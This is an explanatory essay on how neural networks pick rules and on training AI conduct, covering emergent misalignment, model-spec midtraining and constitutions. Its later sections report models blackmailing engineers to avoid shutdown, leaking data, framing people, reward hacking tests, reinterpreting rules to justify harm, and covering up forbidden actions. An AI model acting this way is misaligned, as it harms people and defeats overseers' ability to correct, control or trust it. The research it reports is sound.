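If a 100-bit rule fits 10,000 examples, its error rate is at most 0.74 percent, with 99 percent confidence. This guarantee holds because there are so few short rules that a bad one is unlikely to fit every example by luck. The rule can be written in any language, even an absurd one, as long as someone chooses the language before seeing the data, so the guarantee is not evidence that the world is simple in our terms or in a model's. It applies only to new cases from the same source as the examples.

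Researchers have to be careful when they explain a model's choices by description length. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained small language models on text that contained a false rule for multiplication. The rule added an offset from a table, so a longer table made a longer rule. As the table grew, the models seemed to favor correct answers more, as they would if they preferred short rules. But a model that hasn't learned the table spreads its probability over all the offsets, so adding offsets makes any single wrong answer less likely. That could explain the trend even if the models had no preference for short rules.

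### When the shortcut is shorter than the true rule

A model that prefers short rules can miss the intended one. Yang and colleagues give the example of strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. Among the 30 strings with one to four symbols, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A learner trained on these 30 strings can fit them all with the rule "accept 01 and 0011", which may be shorter than a rule that compares the two blocks, but it would then wrongly reject 000111.

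They tested the same idea on networks that evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1) and keep only the last digit of each result. Doubling 2 gives 4, squaring 4 gives 16, whose last digit is 6, and adding 1 gives 7. One six-layer transformer read the whole written calculation at every step, while another with the same design read only the part it was working on.

Yang and colleagues then planted shortcuts in the training data. In one of six versions, a value from deep inside the calculation always equaled the final answer. In another, the answer depended on whether it came at an even or odd position in the text. The network with access to the full text got at least 99.7 percent of ordinary test problems right. When the shortcut no longer held, its accuracy fell to between 0.3 and 14.7 percent, and between 70 and 99 percent of its answers followed the shortcut. The network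 with the restricted view had no access to the shortcut and still got 86 to 99.7 percent right.

The network that read everything didn't learn the true rule, even though networks of this kind can express it. Yang and colleagues prove that a transformer with the full view can carry out the restricted computation with a fixed number of extra layers and a constant-factor increase in weights. The proof covers an idealized transformer, not the exact networks in the experiment. The experiment also didn't measure the length of either rule, so the network may have learned the shortcut because training reached it sooner.

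More data can change which rule is shortest overall. The cost of stating a rule is paid once, while the cost of its mistakes grows with every example. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use this to predict when a network will switch from one rule to another. If the longer rule has length $L_2$ and wastes $D_2$ bits per example, and the shorter one has length $L_1$ and wastes $D_1$, the longer rule becomes the better choice after

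$$N=\frac{L_2-L_1}{D_1-D_2}$$

examples. One of their illustrations is a network that sorts photos into waterbirds and land birds. The table uses invented costs for three rules it could learn.

| Rule | Length in bits | Bits wasted per example | Total at 100 examples | Total at 5,000 | Total at 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look for water in the background | 20 | 0.35 | **55** | 1,770 | 35,020 |
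| Look at the bird | 200 | 0.05 | 205 | **450** | 5,200 |
| Look at the bird, work out where the photo comes from, and use how common waterbirds are there | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 | **2,000** |

With these numbers, the network should use the background until it has 600 examples, then the bird until it has 36,000, and then everything. Using everything is the most complicated rule and the most accurate one for photos from the same places as the training photos, but it can fail on photos from somewhere new. More data therefore first stops the network from using a shortcut that is too simple, and can later make it learn details that are useful only in the training environment.

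Marty and colleagues report that networks followed the predicted sequence on a task with images of handwritten digits. The shape of the digit was the intended clue, its color was an easy shortcut, and using a third clue, a small watermark, required memorizing many patterns. Real training data contain far more than three competing clues, so nobody can calculate the switching points for a large language model this way.

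### Rules with exceptions

Even a learner with the right bias can't learn a clean rule if the data don't follow one. English has "went" as well as "jumped", and a model that predicts text has to produce both. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, reduce this situation to a form they can solve mathematically. Each input *x* is a list of *d* random numbers. With probability $1-\varepsilon$, its label comes from a rule:

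$$y=\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{w_\star\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)$$

$w_\star$ is a hidden list of *d* weights. The label is +1 if the weighted sum of the numbers is positive and −1 if it is negative. With probability $\varepsilon$, a coin flip decides the label instead, and the example counts as a fact that the learner has to memorize. The learner isn't told which examples are facts. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, a fifth of the examples are facts, but only about a tenth contradict the rule, because about half of the coin flips agree with it.

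Farné and colleagues use two error measures:

$$\mathcal E_{\text{mem}}=\frac{\text{facts in the training data that the learner gets wrong}}{\text{all facts in the training data}}$$

$$\mathcal E_{\text{gen}}=P\big(\text{the learner's label for a new input differs from the rule's}\big)$$

A learner with the rule and nothing else would have a generalization error of 0 and a memorization error of 0.5.

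A linear model, which can only compute a weighted sum of the *d* numbers, has to trade one kind of error against the other. Models with spare capacity can do better. Farné and colleagues analyzed kernel methods, which correspond to extremely wide networks whose internal features stay fixed while the last layer learns. When a tenth of the examples are facts and there are about 2.2 examples per input dimension, the lowest generalization error any method can achieve is 0.201. A kernel method with well-chosen features reached 0.208 while recalling every fact.

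If the features aren't well suited to the task, moderate regularization, here a penalty on large weights, makes the model follow the rule more closely but forget some of the facts. Too strong a penalty harms both. Facts can also make the rule slower to learn. Without facts, a linear classifier can cut its generalization error tenfold with ten times as much data. Calculations suggest that with facts, the linear and kernel methods in the study need about a hundred times as much data for the same reduction.

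Networks that learn their own features can partly avoid this trade-off. Farné and colleagues trained image networks to tell cats from dogs and added 1,228 pictures of automobiles with random labels. In a four-layer network, the setting that worked best on new cats and dogs also recalled every automobile's label. Learning "went" is harder than this test because "go" looks like an ordinary verb, whereas automobiles don't look like cats or dogs, so the network can keep the facts separate from the rule.

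A model that has learned a rule plus memorized facts is complicated to describe in full, since each fact adds to the description. In the spam example, naming one exception among 16 kinds takes 4 bits. But if the facts don't affect other inputs, the model is still easy to predict on new inputs, because it follows the rule there.

Exceptions are harder to learn when they form a rule of their own. In *Lifted State Hypothesis in Large Language Models*, Park and Choi (2026) taught models to label numbers from 1 to 1,000 in two stages. In the first stage, even numbers such as 2, 14 and 22 were labelled positive, odd multiples of 3 negative and odd multiples of 5 positive. The examples contained no multiples of 4. The second stage added multiples of 4, labelled negative, and more examples from the earlier groups, with the same labels as before.

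After the first stage, the models mostly labeled multiples of 4 positive, like the other even numbers. Park and Choi call this lifting: the model treats many inputs as one kind. In the second stage, most models learned that multiples of 4 were negative, but they also began to label numbers such as 14 and 22 negative, even though such numbers were still labeled positive in the examples. They mislabeled odd multiples of 5, which were also positive, less often. So the errors were mostly in the old group of even numbers, and the cause wasn't only a general drift toward labeling numbers negative. The same happened when Park and Choi put the examples in a prompt instead of fine-tuning the models.

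*Lifted Representation Hypothesis in Language Models*, a related paper, calls splitting such a group "shattering". It concludes that models often fail to shatter a group when rules have nested exceptions, and that lifting "often occurs prematurely". Learning the broad rule first was still reasonable, because nothing in the first stage distinguished multiples of 4 from other even numbers, and "even numbers are positive" was the simpler rule. It also often improved final accuracy. With full fine-tuning, all seven main models had higher average accuracy after the two stages (76 to 84 percent) than after learning all four groups together from the start (69 to 81 percent). With a lighter form of fine-tuning, however, the OLMo models did better when they learned everything together.

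A late correction can leave a model with a rule more complicated than either the old rule or the intended one. The intended rule for even numbers has one exception, multiples of 4. The model's rule has that exception plus other, scattered even numbers that the model now gets wrong. Park and Choi also caution that such behavior doesn't reveal exactly which group a model has formed. Parity may explain some of their results, but other properties of the numbers could produce similar changes.

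### When there is no short rule

Some subjects may have no short rule. English speakers say "sensitivity" but "massiveness", and someone who always used the same ending would often be wrong. A model trained to predict how people write is therefore more accurate with a complicated rule that reflects actual usage than with a simple one.

Taste may be similar. The 30 principles in Clifford and colleagues' study predicted only about 65 percent of people's choices on average. Adding principles beyond 20 or 30 hardly helped, and on one dataset it lowered accuracy. Programs that learned how to combine the principles did no better than a majority vote.

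More complicated principles helped somewhat. Clifford and colleagues developed a version of the method that discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones using examples where they fail. Many of the resulting principles contain an exception, such as preferring specific details unless the user asks for brevity. The new principles raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 60.7 to 64.6 percent. In a separate comparison, rewritten principles predicted choices better than principles that had been filtered but not rewritten, so rewriting contributed to the improvement.

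These results don't prove that taste has no short rule. The principles came from language models, which may have missed better ones. Different people also want different things from a chatbot, and the study doesn't report how often two people would make the same choice. If two people agreed 70 percent of the time, a rule that ignored who was choosing could predict at most about 82 percent of choices, even if it always picked the more popular response.

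For ethics, the case that inferred rules are complicated rests more on argument than on measurement. "Keep your promises" is a good rule, but most people would excuse someone for breaking a lunch date to take an injured stranger to the hospital, or for breaking a promise made under threat. Each exception has its own exceptions, and no known short rule matches people's considered judgments in every case. A principle such as "prevent serious harm" can explain many exceptions at once, but people still have to judge how serious a harm must be. A model that learned people's moral judgments accurately would probably have to learn much of this detail.

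### Do larger models find simpler rules?

A more optimistic view is that only small or poorly trained models form complicated rules, and that larger models converge on simple, general solutions. Good evidence supports part of this view. Networks that learn modular addition eventually replace memorized answers with one general method, and the largest language model in Chan and colleagues' partial-exposure test relied more on rules than the smaller ones did. The strongest models of late 2026 score close to 100 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which have definite rules to discover.

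Theory also gives some support. A model that can express many more rules doesn't need many more examples to find a good one. Yang and colleagues calculate that making the set of possible rules a million times larger adds only about 20 bits to the relevant term in the guarantee. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* considers whether simple models succeed because the world produces data that are simple in the relevant way. If so, better learners should find more of this simplicity.

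The argument assumes that a simple general rule exists and that the training data makes it the best choice. When usage is irregular, a larger model can store more of the irregularities. If a shortcut fits all the data, nothing in the data favors the true rule. In the scheme of Marty and colleagues, more data eventually favors the more complicated rule whenever its details improve prediction.

Larger models did not consistently do better in Park and Choi's experiment either. With full fine-tuning, final accuracy rose from 76 to 83 percent as the Gemma models grew from 4 to 27 billion weights, but fell from 82 to 77 percent as the Qwen models grew from 4 to 32 billion. The experiment used one artificial task with 32 examples per stage, so it is weak evidence about scale in general. None of the experiments on shortcuts, exceptions or preferences included the strongest models of late 2026. The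 optimistic view is therefore most credible for subjects such as arithmetic and games, where a short rule exists and the training examples include cases where the shortcuts fail.

### Telling needed complexity from spurious complexity

A rule needs its complexity if a simpler version would be less accurate in the situations where people will use the model. A researcher can check this by writing a simpler version and comparing the two on new cases. If the simpler version does just as well, the extra detail was unnecessary or only recorded individual training examples.

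To find out whether a detail in a rule is spurious, a researcher has to test the rule on cases where features that shouldn't matter have been changed, such as the background of a photo or the position of an answer. New cases from the same source aren't enough, because a shortcut works on those too. A detail is spurious if it helps on familiar cases and hurts on the changed ones. The researcher must decide which features should matter, because the data can't determine this. For example, whether the place where someone took a photo is a fair clue depends on whether the model will be used in new places.

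Training several models on different samples can also help show which details of an inferred rule are needed. Details caused by accidents of one sample should differ between the models, while real exceptions should reappear. But a shortcut that works throughout the data source will also reappear, so agreement between models doesn't show that a detail is needed. More varied training data helps more than additional data of the same kind, because the shortcut fails on it more often.

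A rule that looks complicated may also just need a better description. One network's method for multiplication modulo a prime looked disordered until researchers reordered the numbers by exponent. It helps to try other descriptions before concluding that a model has learned a complicated rule.

How well a short rule predicts a model depends on why the model's own rule is complicated. If the complexity is needed, any short summary of the rule will be wrong in some cases and should come with an estimate of how often. A large, varied sample of the model's behavior will then be a better guide than a simple principle. If the complexity comes from memorized isolated facts, a short rule can still predict the model well on new inputs.

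A shortcut is different because the intended rule predicts the model's answers almost perfectly until conditions change. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, once the planted pattern no longer held, someone who assumed that the network followed the intended rule would have predicted at most 15 percent of its answers, compared with at least 70 percent for someone who knew the shortcut. The network seemed erratic only to people who assumed the wrong rule. People could make the same mistake about values that a model infers from narrow training, where the intended rule is harder to state and the changed conditions are harder to foresee.

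## Teaching conduct by rules, reasons or examples

Developers teach a model how to behave partly by showing it good responses, but these examples don't specify what the model should learn from them. A model shown refusals of requests for fake invoices could learn to oppose fraud, to keep its developer out of trouble or to be wary of invoices. A wrong guess about an arithmetic rule leads to wrong sums, but a model that guesses wrong about conduct can learn a value that nobody meant to teach and act on it in situations very different from its training data.

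### A narrow fault that spreads

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and some of its answers were malicious. They used the term "emergent misalignment" for cases where training on a narrow fault makes a model behave badly in areas the training didn't cover.

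In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI reproduced the effect and found that it doesn't depend on code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer to each. They tested the fine-tuned models on 44 prompts and counted a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent toward people or promoted something illegal or unethical.

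Training on each set of wrong answers made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on correct answers in the same fields did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The scoring may explain part of that difference, because training on obviously wrong answers led to more absurd responses, which Wang and colleagues classed as incoherent rather than misaligned.

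Fine-tuning can't have made the model broadly misaligned only by undoing its training to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had this training. It started with a misalignment score of 7 percent, from a few narrow areas such as advice to vulnerable users, and fine-tuning made it about as broadly misaligned as the ordinary version.

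The effect also appeared when they used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a reasoning model, for inaccurate answers. The model became misaligned in many fields, even though a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example. Some of the models trained this way wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a character, such as a "bad boy persona".

### Why the broad lesson wins

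At least two rules fit the insecure-code data: "write insecure code when someone asks for code" and "harm the user whenever possible". The size principle from the number game would favor the narrower rule, but fine-tuning of this kind usually scores only the model's responses, so predicting that every prompt will be about code doesn't improve the score. Both rules then fit equally well, and which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias. The broad rule may also be shorter for a model, since the narrow rule needs an extra condition limiting the harm to programming.

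Wang and colleagues looked for this bias inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity down into features, to obtain 2.1 million features. They picked 1,000 that became more active after training on wrong answers and tested the effect of adding each one's vector to the model's activity. One of the ten most influential features seemed to represent a toxic persona. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

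The villain character seems to come from pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open models, and adding a single one produced misalignment rates of up to 62 percent in models that had behaved well. A search of a million web documents for text connected with these features found recurring stories about villains and domination. A model trained on such stories already represents a character who gives harmful answers of every kind, so a small change can make the model answer as that character.

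In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (June 2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tested whether changing the learning schedule, which controls how fast the weights change, could lead a model to learn the narrow rule. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules and found no run that fit the training data at least as well as another but behaved much better elsewhere. In most of their experiments, the better a model fit the bad advice, the worse it behaved in general. They cite Soligo and colleagues, who found the general solution much easier to reach than the narrow one, by measures of efficiency and stability.

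The model's state before fine-tuning also affects where the fault spreads. Zhang and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models with their original pretrained model, question by question, and found that average harmlessness scores had a correlation of about 0.3. The model's internal activity on a question before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 percent of the variation in scores afterward. These relationships are moderate, so the training data must matter too.

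They also fine-tuned models on human answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, using either the most downvoted or the most upvoted answers. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. The villain explanation fits the upvoted result less well, because good chemistry answers hardly suggest a villain. Zhang and colleagues note that further training can also overwrite safe behavior learned earlier, which may be what happened here.

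Researchers still disagree about the cause of emergent misalignment and how to measure it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the effect as robust across model families and sizes, but cites evidence that scores change substantially when a different judge grades the same responses. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to cure misaligned models almost at once, but the researchers found that response length explained most of the improvement. When they matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. Wang and colleagues had reported that 200 good examples fully removed the misalignment caused by insecure code, and quick improvements like this now need to be checked for the effect of response length.

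### What a well-meant rule may teach

The same reasoning applies to training that developers intend as safe. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), the new constitution Anthropic published for its models in January 2026, warns that training a model to follow a narrow rule may change its idea of what it is. The example given is a rule to always recommend professional help when a user talks about emotional topics, even in the unusual cases where this doesn't help the person. A model trained this way might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about "meeting the needs of the person".

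That conclusion fits the training examples well. A model that cared about the user would sometimes skip the referral, so a rule of always making it is evidence that the model cares about protecting itself instead. Askell and colleagues don't report an experiment on this example. Emergent misalignment makes the worry plausible, but an unhelpful referral is much milder than sabotaged code, and it is unclear how far such a lesson would generalize to other behavior.

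Askell and colleagues generally prefer good values and judgment to strict rules, and they explain the rules they keep, including a few "hard constraints" on things the model should never do. They want the model to understand its situation well enough to work out their rules itself. Anthropic's previous constitution was a list of standalone principles, but the company now argues that a model has to know why its developers want certain behavior in order to handle new situations. Until 2026, the public case for this view rested mostly on argument.

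### Documents that decide what examples mean

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether an explanation can determine which value a model infers from examples. Between pretraining and fine-tuning, they trained the model on documents that discuss its model spec and are written like ordinary pretraining text rather than conversations. They then fine-tuned it on examples of the desired behavior.

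In their clearest experiment, Li and colleagues used chats in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, for example cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a taste for affordable things, a taste for American things, or only a taste in cheese. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by pro-American values. They trained one copy of Llama 3.1-8B on documents about the first spec and another copy on documents about the second, then fine-tuned both copies on the same chats.

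The copies learned different values. The one trained on documents about affordability preferred cheaper items in art, transportation and fashion, while the other endorsed pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Copies trained on the documents but not the cheese chats showed these values less strongly. The documents seem to have worked like a prior, as the descriptions of fictitious chatbots did for GPT-4o.

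Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more serious problem, agentic misalignment. In these tests, a model working as a company's email agent learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can try to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The spec for this experiment explained how fear of termination can distort judgment and why a model with limited knowledge shouldn't assume that its ends justify its means. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations of one question and one answer, none of which involved email agents.

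The table gives the average rate of harmful actions. The middle column shows results for a method based on OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes a model on good responses and the reasoning that led to them.

| Model | Original rate | Fine-tuning with written reasoning | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

On Qwen2.5-32B, training on the documents first meant that fine-tuning needed only about one-fortieth as many examples to reach a given result. But this advantage can shrink when there are many examples. On Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up at the largest scale, 80,000 examples, where both methods brought the rate close to zero. The test was then too easy to show which was better.

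### Reasons or more rules

Because the documents can teach any spec, Li and colleagues also used them to compare specs. They wrote three versions of a spec with five rules. The first stated only the rules, the second added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third divided each rule into many subrules. The second and third versions were equally long, and the amount of training data was the same for all three.

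Both additions reduced harmful actions compared with the bare rules. They differed more in how they affected what Li and colleagues call policy misuse, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. For example, a model told to protect its company might argue that blackmailing the engineer who wants to shut it down serves the company.

| Spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5 | Policy misuse, Qwen3 |
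|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with more subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons probably help here because they exclude readings that the wording allows. The rule "Protect the company" doesn't mention blackmail, but blackmail would defeat the rule's stated purpose of keeping people's trust. A subrule against blackmail would also work, but only if someone thought to write one. On Qwen3, adding reasons and adding subrules gave results only two points apart, so the evidence that reasons do better comes mainly from one model. That evidence also covers only one kind of failure, and it doesn't show that developers should replace detailed rules with reasons.

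### Teaching Claude why

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with the same problem in its commercial models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this mainly to safety training that consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so that a model acting as an agent with tools relied on what it had learned in pretraining about AIs in dramatic stories. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

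Kutasov and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4 would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. To reduce this misbehavior, they trained it on about 10,000 generated scenarios, very similar to the tests, in which the assistant could have reached its goal unethically but didn't. The training reduced the average rate of misbehavior across the three tests only from 22 to 15 percent.

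Kutasov and colleagues then changed how they produced the examples. While the model was writing its responses, they gave it extra instructions, for example to be open about its uncertainty and to respect human decisions, and removed these instructions before training. The assistant still made the right choice, but its responses now discussed the ethics of the situation more often. With the best instructions, misbehavior fell to about 3 percent, and a larger set of 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1 percent. The scenarios and choices were alike in both experiments, so the difference most likely comes from the reasoning in the responses. Results were similar when they made all the sets the same size.

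A very different dataset of three million tokens matched the result of the 85-million-token set. In its conversations, the user faces a dilemma, such as whether to break a norm to reach a reasonable goal, and the assistant gives advice. The examples contained no agents and no threats of shutdown. The quality of the advice also mattered, because the misbehavior rate was 19 percent without the last step of making the data, in which Claude rewrote each response with the relevant part of the constitution in view.

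The model trained on advice also did best of the experimental models in a broader automated audit. Training on scenarios like the test can improve the score without changing much else, and it makes the test less useful as a warning. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did.

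Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on both cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The stories can include a character's reasons for acting, which an example of good behavior often leaves out. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure which part of the stories matters, and any set of stories about kind and ethical AIs might work as well.

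### The case for explicit rules

Askell and colleagues concede that clear rules make a model's behavior easier to predict, let people see when the model breaks them, and don't depend on the model's good sense. Rules also make manipulation harder, because a user has less room to argue with a model that never does a certain thing than with one that weighs considerations. Askell and colleagues therefore recommend rules where mistakes would be very serious, where a model's judgment may be unreliable, or where flexibility would invite manipulation.

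Rules also let developers steer a model more precisely. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), a paper from Anthropic, compared detailed principles with a single general one. A language model used a written principle to judge which of two responses was better. A preference model learned from these judgments to score responses, and its scores served as the reward for training an assistant. One set of principles targeted five traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. The general principle was roughly "do what's best for humanity".

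The general principle worked surprisingly well. A preference model with 175 billion weights trained on it was only slightly worse at rejecting the five traits than one trained on the specific principles. Human raters judged the resulting assistant to be almost as harmless as one trained on principles about specific harms. But only larger models could recognize many of these traits, and detailed principles still gave better control over particular harms. Kundu and colleagues also point out that a one-sentence constitution leaves an AI system whose workings nobody can inspect to decide what is good for humanity, a drawback their scores don't measure.

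These 2023 models are old, but that objection doesn't depend on their abilities. Someone who disagrees with a detailed rule can find it in the document and propose a change. If people dislike how a model applies "do what's best for humanity", the sentence contains nothing specific for them to correct.

Courts have long combined rules, examples and reasons. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares a model to a judge, who starts from the written rule and then looks at how earlier judges applied it. When several readings fit the earlier cases equally well, the judge chooses one on grounds such as justice or policy, and writes down the reasons for later judges. For a model, a rule might forbid help with weapons, cases might show that questions about kitchen knives are fine, and a stated reason might settle a request that resembles neither. The analogy is limited because a judge can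 reread the rule and the precedents, while a trained model often has to rely on what its weights retain.

A developer can avoid that limit by leaving the principles in the prompt and training the model to apply them. In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with five open models of 7 to 32 billion weights. For each question, the model received 8 to 15 principles drawn at random from a pool of 125. It wrote a draft, criticized the draft against the principles and revised it. Reinforcement learning rewarded revisions that improved on the draft, with a check that the drafts themselves didn't get worse.

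Bell and colleagues then gave the trained models principles that were not in their training. A judging model preferred their responses to those of the original models, which had the same principles in their prompt, in 82.5 to 94.7 percent of comparisons. Part of that advantage could come from having a second draft, but when the original models were also told to criticize and revise, the judging model still preferred the trained models' responses 66.8 to 86.9 percent of the time, so the training had improved how the models applied principles. The trained models also did better than the originals with principles from medicine and finance, which the training hadn't covered.

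This approach suits a hospital or school that wants its own rules for a model and may soon change them. Many of the principles were simple, such as being friendly, and a preferred response doesn't necessarily obey every principle. But Bell and colleagues also found fewer serious violations.

### Reciting without adopting

A model that learns a constitution from documents may learn only to recite it. Kutasov and colleagues tested this and found that models that remembered more of the constitution also answered open questions more in line with it and blackmailed less. But their models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe. This gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, so the model hadn't fully taken on the character it could describe.

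Baines, Bostock and colleagues, who work outside the large AI companies, found a much wider gap in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026). Their models choose which of five ships to send on a trading run. The researchers first trained some models on documents about a seven-clause charter and others on documents about maximizing profit. They then trained all the models on the task, using 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice.

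In new cases where the two conflicted, the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90 percent of the time if it had read about the charter. After Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time. In conversation, however, its answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before.

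Baines and colleagues take this as a sign that the effect of the documents is brittle, but an ideal learner would do roughly the same. Suppose a profitable choice in a conflicting case has a 95 percent chance under the rule "maximize profit" and, allowing for some mistakes, a 5 percent chance under "follow the charter". Each such example then multiplies the odds in favor of profit by 19, and ten of them multiply the odds by about 6 trillion. 164 examples would outweigh any reasonable prior in favor of the charter. The result is still a practical concern, because real training data is full of responses that don't quite match the developer's intentions, and a developer who relied on chatting with the model wouldn't notice the change.

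Another experiment by Baines and colleagues is harder to explain this way. They fine-tuned models on examples that followed five of the charter's clauses and never involved the other two. No example contradicted those two clauses, and the models had been given documents about them. Yet GLM-4.5-Air followed the two clauses only 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that hadn't been given documents about the charter. For a 27-billion-weight Gemma model, the figures were 37 and 26 percent. The benefit was smaller still when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone following them. In this setting, models learned much less from descriptions than from demonstrations.

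Kutasov and colleagues report better results, but the two studies differ in almost everything, including the models, the quality of the documents and the later training. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may not match what the companies do. The companies mostly test their own models with their own tests. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out situations in which Claude would still cause harm, and they don't fully understand why the documents work.

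### When training rewards the wrong thing

Reinforcement learning can reward a model, sometimes unintentionally, for breaking its rules. In coding tasks, for example, a model may earn the reward by tricking the automatic tests instead of fixing the program, which researchers call reward hacking. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) examined whether learning a constitution first protects a model against such rewards.

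In one experiment, researchers taught GPT-OSS-20b a constitution with five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. Without the constitution, the share of these requests that the model answered harmfully rose from 8 to 82 percent in 60 training steps. With the constitution, the share reached 60 percent after 60 steps and had about caught up after 120. The rise was just as slow in a model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm, so the delay didn't come from that rule.

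The constitution had a clearer effect on the models' reasoning. In 92 percent of their harmful answers, models that had learned it argued that their rules didn't apply, for example because a shiv is "just a small weapon". The model without the constitution did this in only 34 percent of its harmful answers and often gave no justification. The models trained on the constitution had retained their rules but reinterpreted them to reach the rewarded answer. Khursheed and colleagues mention a similar incident outside the laboratory, in which a Claude model kept attacking real computer systems while arguing that they were simulated.

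Someone who reads the reasoning can at least see such arguments. In the reward-hacking experiment, the models with the constitution still learned to cheat on coding tasks, and on one of the two coding tests, monitors caught fewer of their hacks than of the original model's. But on simpler tasks unlike those in training, they cheated about half as often as the original model.

Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions with and without reasons and found little difference, which seems to contradict Li and colleagues and Kutasov and colleagues. However, the reasons in their constitution were odd because they derived every rule from American interests. For example, the model was supposed to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world's trust. This reason gives little guidance on what counts as harm, and it is easy to argue that one answer to one user won't damage that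 lead. The experiment also used only one small model, trained once on each constitution. It shows that adding a reason isn't always enough, but it isn't a good test of reasons that explain what a rule protects.

Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The update came out in December, seven months after another Anthropic team published *Teaching Claude Why*, and after incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

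Bad lessons seem to spread more easily than good ones partly because researchers judge them by different standards. They say that misalignment has spread if a model gives malicious answers to some of a few dozen unrelated questions, but that good behavior has generalized only if the model almost never fails. By these standards, a model that behaves well in 95 percent of new situations shows both that misalignment has spread and that alignment training has not fully generalized. Bad lessons also don't always spread. Neither form of misdirected reward in Khursheed and colleagues' study made GPT-OSS-20b broadly malicious.
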